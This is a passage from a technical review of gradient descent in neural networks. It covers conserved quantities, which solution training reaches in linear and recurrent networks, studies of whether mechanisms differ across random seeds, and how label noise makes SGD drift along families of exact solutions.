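dvᵢ/dt = M·uᵢ and duᵢ/dt = Mᵀ·vᵢ,

where the matrix M measures the remaining error and is the same for every neuron. It follows that vᵢ·vⱼ − uᵢ·uⱼ stays constant for every pair of neurons i and j, including i = j.

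The feedforward network that returns −x has two hidden neurons and four weights, so gradient flow conserves three numbers. These confine training to a curve that crosses the three-dimensional set of solutions at a single point. If a is the vector of outgoing weights and b is the vector of incoming weights, gradient flow multiplies a + b by some positive number and divides a − b by the same number. Only one such number gives a·b = −1, so the starting weights determine which solution training reaches.

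In a linear network with more layers, the matrix Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers, because Wₗ₊₁ᵀ·(dWₗ₊₁/dt) and (dWₗ/dt)·Wₗᵀ are the same product of the error matrix and the layers' weight matrices.

This law can also determine which piece training reaches. Suppose a network has two square layers and the data fix an invertible end-to-end matrix. The solution set then has two pieces, one where W₂ has a positive determinant and one where it has a negative determinant. If W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ has only positive eigenvalues at the start, W₂ can never become singular, so its determinant keeps its initial sign and the piece is known before training begins. In the smallest network, the larger of the two weights determined the arm for the same reason.

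Recurrent networks have fewer conserved quantities because tying removes symmetries. A linear recurrent network with trainable input weights b and output weights c still allows any change of hidden coordinates. If all its weights learn at the same rate, this symmetry gives the conserved matrix

WWᵀ − WᵀW + bbᵀ − ccᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the conserved matrix sum to |b|² − |c|², the squared length of the input weights minus that of the output weights. The two-neuron task allows no change of hidden coordinates, so it has no conserved quantity of this kind.

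### The linear two-neuron task

With one step, the loss doesn't depend on the second column of W, so training leaves that column at its starting value. The first column goes straight to (0, 1). The solutions therefore have the same distribution as the starting values of the second column. Turner and colleagues drew all four starting weights uniformly from −3 to 3, so the solutions are spread evenly over a square.

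With two steps, the scatter plot of end-to-end matrices A was very uneven, since only some A have real square roots. The plot can't show how the runs divide between the two branches of the solution set, because W and −W have the same square and appear as the same point. Turner and colleagues therefore added W₁₁ as a third axis to separate the branches.

For an even number of steps, W and −W have the same loss, so the training path from −W is the mirror image of the path from W. If W and −W are also equally likely as starting points, mirror-image pieces receive equal shares of the runs. With two steps, the two pieces are mirror images, so each receives half of the successful runs. With four steps, the piece with eigenvalue angles below 45° has the same share as the piece above 135°, and the two middle pieces have equal shares. Symmetry doesn't determine how the runs divide between these two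 pairs. For an odd number of steps, changing the sign of W changes the sign of the output, so this argument doesn't apply.

For small starting weights, we can also say which start leads to which piece of the two-step task. To first order, only the lower left entry of W² affects the slopes. With τ as the trace of W, this gives

dτ/dt = 4W₂₁ and dW₂₁/dt = 2τ.

The combination τ + √2·W₂₁ grows exponentially, and τ − √2·W₂₁ shrinks. The initial sign of the growing combination therefore determines which piece gradient descent reaches, as the sign of w₁ + w₂ does in the smallest network. A start with a slightly negative trace can still end in the piece with positive trace if W₂₁ is large enough.

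Only one direction grows, so runs that start from very small weights all follow nearly the same path, up to sign. Numerically, that path leads to about [0.43, −0.20; 0.92, 0.66] or its negative. The first matrix has a complex pair of eigenvalues with angles of about ±37°. So training from tiny weights reaches nearly the same solution within a given piece every time, even though each piece is an infinite two-dimensional family.

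### The same task with tanh and ReLU neurons

In the nonlinear version of the task, the state x follows dx/dt = −x + W·tanh(x) and must reach the same target at time 10. Turner and colleagues trained their 10,000 networks with Adam, drawing each initial weight uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The equal-shares argument doesn't apply, because the term −x stays the same when W changes sign.

Turner and colleagues found three kinds of dynamics among the solutions:

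- A stable fixed point near the target attracts the state, which then stays there.
- A limit cycle passes near the target, so the state reaches it at time 10 and keeps circling.
- The activity first grows, passes through the target and then decays to zero.

The plane in which they saw one continuous surface and separate islands of solutions passes through one solution of each kind.

The types of dynamics don't match the surface and the islands one to one. Close to zero, tanh(x) is nearly x, so the state changes at the rate (W − I)x. The zero state is stable if both eigenvalues of W have real parts below 1. If the real part of a complex pair rises above 1, activity starts to spiral outwards, and tanh can limit it to a cycle. If a real eigenvalue rises above 1, nonzero fixed points can appear. Such a qualitative change is called a bifurcation, and Turner and colleagues found one along the continuous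 surface. Two networks joined by a path of solutions can therefore have different types of dynamics, and the type that training finds depends on whether it reaches the surface or a particular island, and on where it ends up there.

With ReLU in place of tanh, the limit cycles disappeared. Some ReLU networks still had nonzero fixed points. Others had a stable zero state with a large temporary rise in activity. In a third group, the state passed the target and then grew without limit, which can't happen in a tanh network because tanh limits the input that each neuron receives. The comparison doesn't isolate the bias of gradient descent, because changing the activation changes the solution set as well as the path that training takes through it.

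### Why small weights lead to aligned solutions

In Qian and Pehlevan's memory task, a linear network must return the size of a pulse after a delay. With 100 neurons, the solution set has 10,199 dimensions, but training from small weights reaches only a very small part of it.

At first the output is nearly zero, and the recurrent weights W are too small to affect the gradients. The input weights b and output weights c then each grow in the other's direction. As in the two-weight network, their sum grows while their difference shrinks, so both soon point along r, the average of their starting directions. The gradient for W is proportional to cbᵀ, so W also grows into a rank-one matrix along r.

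After this alignment, three numbers describe the whole network: the strengths w, b and c of the recurrent, input and output weights along r. The output at the end of the delay is z·bc·e^((w−1)τ). Qian and Pehlevan show that the flow conserves b² − c² and, when b = c, also w − (τ/2)b². Both are close to zero for small starts, so b = c and w = (τ/2)b². Requiring the correct output then gives

(2/τ)·w·e^((w−1)τ) = 1,

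which has a single solution for w. The direction r still depends on the seed, but it affects only the hidden coordinates. All runs from sufficiently small weights therefore learn nearly the same response over time.

For τ = 1, the solution is w ≈ 0.69, and activity decays. For τ = 2, w is exactly 1, which holds the activity constant. For longer delays, w exceeds 1 and the network is unstable. With τ = 5, w is about 1.15, so the output is correct at time 5 but keeps growing afterwards. Gradient descent alone produces the alignment, but Qian and Pehlevan obtain the stable solution of minimum weight only by preventing w from rising above 1 during training. The flow then brings b and c to 1, which gives the persistent mode described earlier.

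In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) found the same two phases in a harder task. Their network receives white noise and must output a running total in which past inputs fade at the rate c\*. The target therefore specifies the response at all times, not only at the end of a delay. When training starts from small weights, the input and output weights align first. One eigenvalue of W then separates from the others and moves towards 1 − c\*, which gives the correct rate of fading. The equations for the aligned network closely matched the training of a network with 250 neurons.

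The alignment phase lengthens only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, so each tenfold reduction adds roughly the same amount of time. After this phase, the loss falls abruptly because its slopes become steep as the eigenvalue nears its target. The task doesn't require this one-dimensional solution, since Bordelon and colleagues also construct long feedforward chains whose loss falls exponentially with the number of neurons. Training from small weights does not reach these chains.

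A target that oscillates as it fades needs two eigenvalues, and how gradient descent reaches them depends on the size of the starting weights. When the weights start very small, one eigenvalue separates from the rest along the negative real axis and a second follows. The two then meet and leave the axis as a complex pair. When the weights start larger, the pair separates along a different route. Bordelon and colleagues could not predict this separation analytically, so their detailed equations for the oscillating case start with the two eigenvalues already separated.

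### Larger starting weights

When the starting weights are large enough, training can succeed without changing the recurrent weights much, which theorists call lazy learning. The eigenvalues of a large random recurrent matrix fill a disc around zero, whose radius σ grows with the size of the weights. If the required eigenvalue 1 − c\* is already inside the disc, the network can combine its existing timescales to produce the target. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, Bordelon and colleagues prove that lazy learning is possible exactly when c\* lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ.

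For c\* = 0.3, this requires σ above 0.7. In a simulation with σ = 0.98, the eigenvalues did not visibly move during training. With the same architecture and target, a small start leads to a mechanism with one dominant direction, while this large start leads to a mixture of many.

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, saw a related effect in nonlinear networks. They trained networks of 256 tanh neurons on three tasks from neuroscience: remembering the signs of pulses, choosing between noisy signals according to context, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They varied the strength g of the random starting recurrent weights W₀ and examined the difference ΔW between the final and starting weights.

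When the recurrent weights started at zero, replacing ΔW with a matrix of rank 2, 4 or 6, depending on the task, still brought the loss to about zero. With nonzero starting weights, a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5 percent of its initial value. Training thus changed W in only a few directions. As g increased, ΔW became smaller and W₀ made up most of the final matrix, much as the second column in the one-step task was left over from the start.

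The learned change ΔW depended on the particular random matrix W₀ that training started from. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and kept ΔW, performance deteriorated sharply except when W₀ was very weak. Two runs with different seeds may therefore learn changes of similarly low rank that are not interchangeable.

Stronger starting weights also made learning faster, up to the point where activity became chaotic. For a linear model, Schuessler and colleagues estimate that, to first order, the learning time is multiplied by (1 − g²)², which is about 0.41 for g = 0.6. This estimate is for a task that depends only on the final steady output.

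### Noise selects a direction

In the small-start theories, the direction of the aligned solution is random. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows that noise inside the network can select this direction. Vastola and Rajan add noise to the fading-memory model of Bordelon and colleagues. *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca and colleagues, 2025) also studies this kind of task. Some directions of the state are noisier than others, and training minimises the error from noise together with the error in the average response.

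During alignment, the input and output weights grow more slowly in noisier directions. With no weight penalty, and with a target fading rate and a natural decay rate of 1, the growth rate is 0.31 in a direction with noise level 1 and 0.21 in a direction with noise level 2. Growth is exponential, so the least noisy direction dominates after enough time. The result then depends much less on the starting weights than it does without noise.

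With noise, the difference between input and output strength is also no longer conserved. A strong input with a weak output gives the same average response as a balanced network, but passes less noise to the output. Without a penalty on the weights, the input strength therefore grows without limit while the output strength shrinks towards zero. Some noise always reaches the output at finite weights, so the noisy networks are not exact solutions, but they show how a small extra term in the loss can select among solutions with equal task loss.

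### Runs that miss zero loss

A network may have exact solutions that training rarely reaches. Şimşek and colleagues generated targets with a network of four sigmoid neurons, then trained wider networks to reproduce them from 50 random starts at each width. Every run with 45 hidden neurons reached an exact solution to numerical precision. Only a fraction of the runs with five hidden neurons did, even though one extra neuron is enough to connect all the solutions that differ only in how the original four neurons are numbered.

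Stopping too early doesn't easily explain the failures. Şimşek and colleagues trained on all 1,681 inputs at once with Adam, then used a second optimiser for up to 1,000 seconds to find the nearest minimum. One of the five-neuron networks they plot got stuck at a local minimum, where the loss is positive but every small change to the weights increases it. In a similar test with three hidden layers, slightly widened networks usually failed, while very wide ones consistently succeeded.

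Şimşek and colleagues relate the failures to saddles, points where all slopes are zero but some directions still lead downhill. A zero-slope point in a narrow network reappears in a wider network when neurons are duplicated, and renumbering the neurons produces many copies of it. They calculate that these copies greatly outnumber the parts of the solution set when the original network is large and the wider one has only a few spare neurons. The reverse is true when the wider network has many spare neurons.

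The count is less decisive at width five, which their own experiment uses. There, the solutions form 360 flat subspaces. Each distinct zero-slope point of a three-neuron network contributes 150 subspaces, and each one of a two-neuron network contributes 30. Subspaces of saddles and other non-solutions therefore outnumber the solution subspaces only if the narrower networks have several such points. The count also doesn't measure the size of each subspace's basin, so the experiment is better evidence that wider networks are easier to train.

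Some runs that appear to have failed would reach an exact solution with more training. Zhang and colleagues show that training from small initial weights can pass near a series of saddles, and near each one the network behaves like a narrower network. A linear network gains rank in stages, and a ReLU network gains kinks. The loss stays nearly constant near each saddle, then drops when another direction or neuron becomes active. If training stops on one of these plateaus, the network has positive loss and a simpler mechanism than the exact solution it might have reached later.

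In Vastola and Rajan's model, a penalty on large weights prevents the network from reducing noise by making its input weights ever larger. Above a critical noise level, the total loss is lowest at zero output, so the network learns to ignore its input instead of solving the task. For a target fading rate of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.2, their formula gives a critical level of about 2.15. If the input and output strengths are instead fixed at 1, the critical level is 3, and above it training makes the memory fade ever faster.

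## What do larger recurrent networks learn when only the seed changes?

For the linear two-neuron task, we can work out which starting weights lead to which piece of the solution set. This is impractical with dozens or hundreds of neurons, so researchers train many networks and compare what they have learned. Two such comparisons seem to disagree. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of networks on three tasks and found that nearly all the networks trained on the same task learned much the same computation. Turner and colleagues used three other tasks and found several qualitatively different computations for each.

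### One computation in activity of different shapes

Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied much more than the seed. They combined four recurrent architectures with two activations, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 neurons) and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 seeds, for 2,880 networks per task. One architecture was the plain ("vanilla") recurrent network. The other three, including the LSTM and the GRU, have gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. If a mechanism appears in all these configurations, changing only the seed is unlikely to alter it.

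The clearest case is the 3-bit flip-flop task. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must show the last pulse on its own input. The outputs have eight possible combinations, and a typical network stores each in a stable fixed point, with the eight points roughly at the corners of a cube. Saddle points between the corners attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, which guides it from one corner to another when a pulse arrives.

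To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each one 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where the state went. The results form a graph whose nodes are the fixed points and whose arrows show the probabilities of moving between them. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

The shape of the activity was much less consistent. A standard similarity measure, based on how well a linear transformation can align two networks' activity, grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks even scored as more similar than trained ReLU and trained tanh networks. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute differently.

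The results were similar on the other two tasks. Networks trained to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency had one fixed point per frequency, at the centre of the loop that the state followed. In context-dependent integration, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a signal that selects one of them, and it must output the running sum of the selected stream. The networks stored the sum as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, called a line attractor. The vanilla networks added up the inputs along a single direction of activity, whereas the gated networks used many directions.

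The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so on the flip-flop task Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network that did not have the most common number. This removed less than 10 percent of the networks, but those are the ones most likely to use another mechanism. The result therefore describes a large majority of the networks and leaves open how the rest work. The line attractors also differed somewhat between tanh and ReLU networks, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues write of "hints of universality".

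### Several mechanisms for one task

Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla tanh networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience:

- In interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and then a Set pulse 20 to 50 steps later. It must produce a Go pulse after waiting the same number of steps again.
- In interval discrimination, two pulses mark out two successive intervals of 10 to 30 steps each, and the sign of the output must show which interval was longer.
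- In delayed discrimination, two pulses of different strengths arrive with a delay between them, and the sign of the output must show which was stronger.

Two of the networks trained on interval reproduction use very different mechanisms. One runs through the same sequence of states in both intervals. The Ready pulse starts this sequence as a countdown, and the Set pulse moves the state to another point in the sequence. If the Set pulse comes much later than in training, the countdown runs out and the network produces a Go pulse without receiving Set. The other network uses separate regions of its state space for the two intervals. After Ready, its activity moves along an almost circular path, and if no Set pulse comes, it settles into a limit cycle.

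To sort all the networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph of its dynamics:

1. They let the network run without input from a chosen state and recorded each state it passed through as a node, together with the output there.
2. They injected the task's pulses at states where these could arrive, and connected the resulting states to the graph with arrows labelled by the pulse.
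3. From each new state, they let the network run until its activity repeated or almost stopped.
4. They merged paths that converged. The test was the distance between two states divided by their average speed, so slow-moving states had to be closer together to count as the same.
5. They repeatedly simplified groups of up to four nodes. The remaining nodes differed in their output or in the inputs that could come before or after them.

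Networks with the same final graph belong to the same type. The second network's limit cycle appears in its graph as a node with an arrow back to itself that needs no input. The graph does not show how long each stage lasts.

A few graphs accounted for most of the networks.

| Task | Architecture | Main types | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | vanilla | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | vanilla | 4 | 88% |
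| Delayed discrimination | vanilla | 8 | 69% |
| Interval reproduction | GRU | 5 | 87% |
| Interval reproduction | LSTM | 5 | 87% |

Some types appeared in all three architectures, but at different frequencies. According to the paper's main text, the most common GRU type occurred in none of the 400 vanilla networks, although a figure caption describes it as rare.

The strongest evidence for real diversity comes from delayed discrimination, where networks store the same information in different ways during ordinary trials. One network stores the strength of the first pulse at an approximate fixed point, with a different point for each strength. Another stores it in limit cycles and still answers correctly, even though the delay varies and the second pulse can arrive at any stage of the cycle. When Turner and colleagues tested the limit-cycle network with stronger pulses and longer delays than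 in training, its output began to oscillate.

Some differences between types don't affect the task. Two of the four main types in interval reproduction behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. The number of types also depends on how close two paths must be before the method merges them. Because the 400 networks had 20, 30, 40 or 50 neurons, each type's share of them reflects differences in size as well as seed.

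Turner and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a network's type from its activity during ordinary trials. They trained a classifier on features such as the curvature and speed of the state's path. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.46 for delayed discrimination and 0.45 for interval discrimination. The types therefore differ during the trained task, but these features only partly identify them.

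### Types and pieces

Turner and colleagues conclude that their solutions "are isolated in parameter space", but they demonstrated separate regions only for the two-neuron network. For the larger networks, they classified the solutions by their dynamics and did not look for paths in weight space between the different types.

In the two-neuron task, solutions with different dynamics can belong to the same piece. The same could be true of a larger network that stores information in fixed points and one that stores it in limit cycles.

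The larger networks may not have exact solutions. In interval reproduction, a vanilla network with 50 neurons has 2,751 weights and biases. A trial has a target at each of its 200 steps, so the 512 training trials give about 100,000 equations. Many of these repeat, but even one trial for each of the 31 possible intervals gives 6,200. There are more equations than unknowns, so by the earlier counting argument we should expect no exact solutions for generic targets. But the targets here are mostly zeros and far from generic, so exact solutions may still exist.

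Training stopped when the mean squared error reached 10⁻⁴, so the experiment sampled a region of low loss. Such a region can be connected even if the exact solutions inside it are not, as with the two curves w₁·w₂ = 0.01. The earlier proof that very wide recurrent networks have a connected solution set does not apply to networks of this size, because it requires more than 200,000 neurons for 512 trials of 200 steps.

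### Does an output at every moment leave less freedom?

The two surveys differ in their networks as well as their tasks. Turner and colleagues used smaller networks, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied a weight penalty to all of theirs. But one experiment suggests that the task matters. Turner and colleagues also trained vanilla networks of 25, 30 and 35 neurons on context-dependent integration, the task used in the earlier survey. All of them formed an approximate line attractor, which matches that survey's result.

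These networks still differed in degree. Turner and colleagues gave them specially designed inputs that added up to zero, so the correct final output was zero. Their errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training loss. Further training reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that the key factor is when a task demands an informative output. In the flip-flop and integration tasks, the output must show the stored information at every step. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, so the state must always be somewhere that gives this sum the right value. Delayed discrimination also has a target at every step, but during the delay that target is zero whatever the strength of the first pulse. The memory can therefore stay still, drift or circle as long as it does not affect the output.

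The conjecture can be read as a claim about which solutions exist or about which ones training finds. An ideal test of either claim would change only the timing of the informative output. The later experiments below change other things too, but they still show where the simple form of the conjecture is hard to defend.

### Measuring how much runs vary

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each condition. The tasks were flip-flop memory, delayed discrimination, sine waves and keeping track of a moving position. Most experiments used networks with 128 tanh neurons. Training stopped soon after the mean squared error fell to a threshold between 0.001 and 0.05, depending on the task.

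They measured variation between runs in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted a linear map that predicts each network's next state from its recent activity, and compared these maps after rotating or reflecting them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they took the distance between two recurrent matrices after renumbering the neurons to make the matrices as similar as possible. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and measured how much the loss varied between networks.

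| What increases | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Network size | falls | falls | falls |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | falls | falls | falls |

Feature learning, the opposite of lazy learning, reshapes a network's activity during training. With more feature learning, networks trained from different seeds had more similar dynamics but responded less similarly to trials longer than those used in training. Similar dynamics on the training task therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour outside it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the trial lengths used in training.

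The effect of size holds when the strength of feature learning stays fixed. But enlarging a network in the usual way also makes learning lazier, which can increase the variation in dynamics. So the fact that one survey used larger networks isn't enough to explain why the two surveys disagree.

The weight measure accounts for renumbering units but not for flipping their signs, so two tanh networks that compute the same function can be far apart by this measure. The distance between sign-flipped copies grows with the size of the weights. Harder tasks and stronger feature learning move the weights further from their starting values, so some of the rise in weight variation may come from sign flips.

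An experiment by Huang and colleagues comes close to testing the output conjecture. In delayed discrimination, the network reports only which pulse was stronger, and they added a second output for the size of the difference. The dynamics became more alike across seeds, and the networks developed additional line attractors. This fits the idea that more demanding outputs leave less freedom. But the new output also required the network to remember more and did not have to be informative at every moment.

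Lengthening the delay in the same task had the same effect on dynamics. This doesn't fit the conjecture well, because a longer delay adds steps at which the output carries no information. Some ways of storing a number probably work over a short delay but fade or drift too much over a longer one. If so, the need to remember the number can limit which mechanisms work, even when the output carries no information.

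These average distances between networks do not show how many mechanisms the networks learned. Suppose 50 networks split evenly into two types, with identical dynamics within each type. Of the 1,225 pairs, 625 contain one network of each type, so the average distance is about half the distance between the types. A single broad cluster could have the same average. If the average falls, one type may have disappeared, or all the networks may have moved closer together.

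### How delay and learning rate select a mechanism

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks on delayed-response tasks. In the main task, a network receives one of two cues for 30 milliseconds and, after a delay, responds on the matching output for 50 milliseconds.

Each network learned one of two mechanisms. In some networks, the state moves slowly through a region of slow points and leaves it in time for the response. In others, the state follows a limit cycle that reaches the region where the network responds at the right moment. Both mechanisms give the correct output during the trial. If the network keeps running afterwards, the limit cycle produces the response repeatedly, while the state of a slow-point network settles down.

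The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affects which mechanism appears. To explain this, Kurtkaya and colleagues use two models with one adjustable number r. Their slow-point model is

dx/dt = x² + r.

If r is small and positive, x slows down near zero and takes about π/√r to pass it. A delay of T therefore requires r to be about (π/T)². In the limit-cycle model, x = sin(2πrt) first changes sign at time 1/(2r), so the same delay requires r = 1/(2T).

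A small error ε in r changes the delay by about εT³/(2π²) in the slow-point model and by 2εT² in the limit-cycle model. For long delays, the slow-point solution is therefore much more sensitive to small changes in its parameter, and large training steps easily overshoot it. From the shape of the loss, Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that doubling the delay reduces the largest usable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and by a factor of 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At long delays, a range of learning rates can thus still produce limit cycles but not slow points.

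The trained networks followed this pattern, with slow points appearing mainly at short delays and limit cycles becoming more common as the delay grew. Above a critical learning rate, the networks didn't learn the task. In the main task, this critical rate fell by a factor of about five for each doubling of the delay. The delay and the learning rate affect how likely a network is to learn each mechanism, but the seed can still matter where both are available.

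Requiring the networks to return to zero output for a short period after responding changed the result even more. Slow-point solutions disappeared from the sample, and limit cycles replaced them. A state that settles in the responding region would now give the wrong output, whereas a cycle leaves that region on its own. The extra target is zero for both cues, so it carries no information about the memory. An output can therefore restrict which mechanisms networks learn without being informative in the conjecture's sense.

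### Rhythms that cancel in the average

Different mechanisms can also solve a task that requires an informative output almost all the time. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms. A short pulse selects one of four frequency bands (theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest), and the network must then keep producing that rhythm for several seconds. Training also adjusts each neuron's time constant, which determines how quickly the neuron responds.

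The output is the average activity of all the neurons, and the loss measures only how much of this average's power lies in the required band. Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks that differed only in their seed, and each reached a loss below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The networks learned two ways to remove the alpha rhythm when switching to beta. In seven runs, the neurons' alpha oscillations died down. In the other 13, the neurons kept oscillating at alpha frequencies but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancelled in the average. In one of these networks, 98 of the 100 neurons kept more than half of their alpha amplitude. The neurons' alpha amplitude almost doubled on average, yet hardly any alpha rhythm remained in the output.

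Yamaguti and Nakamura chose the boundary between the two groups after seeing that the strength of the remaining alpha oscillations had two separate peaks across runs. Other features varied only by degree. For example, the correlation between the neurons' amplitudes in the beta and gamma rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. The role of fast neurons was more consistent. When Yamaguti and Nakamura held the fastest 10 percent of neurons at their average activity, beta and gamma power typically fell to almost zero, whereas most of it remained when they did the same to the slowest 10 percent.

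The networks in this study therefore share some parts of their mechanism and differ in others, so neither "universal" nor "diverse" describes them fully. The result also shows that the timing of the output is not all that matters, since the rhythm must be present throughout. The loss does not fix the rhythm's exact waveform or each neuron's contribution, which allows the cancellation seen between neurons.

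### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Conversely, all runs can learn the same mechanism even when the task leaves the output uninformative for a long time. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 tanh networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four initial recurrent weight strengths. In their MemoryPro task, a network receives an angle, stores it through a delay, and outputs it only after a cue disappears.

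As in delayed discrimination, the output during the delay carries no information about the memory. But the ordinary networks consistently stored the angle on a ring of fixed points. When it was time to respond, the ring rotated into a position where it affected the output. So an uninformative output during the delay is not enough to produce several types of solution. The comparison with Turner and colleagues is limited because their graphs also separate networks by what they do outside the trained conditions. A finer classification might divide the ring solutions too.

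The ordinary networks also learned similar solutions on the flip-flop task and on context-dependent integration, with the same fixed points and line attractors as in the 2019 survey. To find out whether other solutions were possible, Qian and Pehlevan first trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty that was high when a linear formula could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's, and a third with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

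The penalty ignores the part of the activity that determines the output, because two networks that solve the task must match there. It measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. If it measured the reverse, the new network could copy the reference solution and still lower its penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

On context-dependent integration, the penalised networks oscillated instead of moving along a line attractor. The ordinary networks used a different region of state space for each context. In the first penalised network, the contexts differed mainly in the shape of the path the state followed. On the flip-flop task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed points for the eight answers. The second had unstable fixed points at the corners of the cube.

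The flip-flop task requires an informative output at every step, yet a network can perform it, at least approximately, without storing its memories in stable fixed points. The agreement between ordinary runs must therefore come partly from a bias in training toward simple dynamics. The output conjecture could still be right about which solutions training finds, but it looks wrong as a claim that only one mechanism can do such a task.

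Qian and Pehlevan trained only two penalised networks per task, too few to show how common such solutions are. The penalised networks usually performed worse than the ordinary ones under the training conditions, and their flip-flop outputs had small but visible errors. It is unclear whether they are close to exact solutions or whether the penalty keeps them at a higher loss. They did better than the ordinary networks in some unfamiliar conditions. On MemoryPro, the first penalised network was much more accurate than the ordinary ones when the noise was strong and the delay took up most of the trial, but much less accurate when the delay was short.

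## Can a trained network move from one exact solution to another?

Plain gradient descent can't move a network off an exact solution. The loss is never negative, so it is at a minimum wherever it is zero. The gradient there is zero, so the next step has length zero. This is true even if the solution belongs to a continuous family of exact solutions.

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes at each step from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. This randomness vanishes at an exact solution. The network fits every example there, so the loss on each example has zero slope and every minibatch gives a step of length zero. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, note that minibatch training stays at such a solution even if the network does badly on new data. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier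 (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compare several kinds of noise in the limit of small steps. Minibatch noise does not move the weights along the solution set on either of the two time scales on which the other kinds do.

Sampling noise does affect the weights before the fit is exact, or when no network can fit all the data. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) studies two weights u and w in a row, with loss (uwx − y)² for input x and target y. Gradient flow conserves u² − w², but with minibatches this difference shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance across examples of the loss's slope with respect to uw. In the paper's simulation, the targets contained random errors, so no value of uw fit every example, and the weights became equal in size. If the network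 fits every example, the variance is zero and the shrinking stops.

### Noise in the targets

Adding fresh random errors to the targets at every step keeps gradient descent from stopping at an exact solution. This is called label noise, and some practitioners use it because it can improve performance on new data.

We can add label noise to the two-weight network by replacing its target of 1 with 1 + ε at each step, where ε is σ or −σ with equal probability. The error against the noisy target is then e = 1 + ε − w₁w₂. Each step multiplies C = w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²e², as in ordinary training with finite steps. Without label noise, e goes to zero and C settles at some value, but with label noise, e² stays near σ² even on the solution hyperbola.

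Suppose training has reached the solution (2, 0.5), where C = 3.75, and continues with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. Each step reduces C by about 0.01 percent, so C halves in a little under 7,000 steps, while an ordinary error near this solution halves about every eight steps. After 70,000 steps both weights are within about 0.1 percent of 1, apart from a small jitter.

The balanced solution (1, 1) is also the flattest on its arm. The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which adds up the curvature in all directions. On the hyperbola, the trace equals 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 1).

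### Why the drift has a direction

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains the drift for any smooth family of exact solutions, assuming that the loss has positive curvature in every direction that leads off the family.

1. Noise knocks the weights off the family and the slope pulls them back. The two effects balance at a typical distance proportional to √η.
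2. Along the family no slope pulls the weights back, so even a very small steady push accumulates.
3. Slightly off the family, the slope has a small component along it, towards places where the valley is wider. This component depends on the square of the displacement, so it doesn't average out when the displacement changes sign.
4. The squared displacement is proportional to η, and each step multiplies the slope by η again. The weights therefore drift by an amount proportional to η² per step, and noticeable movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

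Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate the sideways push with the loss (xy)², which is zero along the x-axis. The slope in x is 0.06 at both (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), while the slope in y is 1.8 at the first point and −1.8 at the second. From either point, gradient descent quickly returns y to zero and also reduces x a little, moving toward the wider part of the valley.

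Li and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, training with label noise moves the weights smoothly within the family of exact solutions, descending the trace of the Hessian. The weights do not take a random walk along the family, because label noise pushes them only in directions that change the outputs.

On the hyperbola, this drift rebalances the weights without changing the function, but on other families it changes the function too. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports experiments on deep linear networks trained on data that only partly determine the end-to-end matrix. After the loss reached zero, label noise kept reducing both the trace of the Hessian and the sum of the singular values of the end-to-end matrix, and predictions on new data improved.

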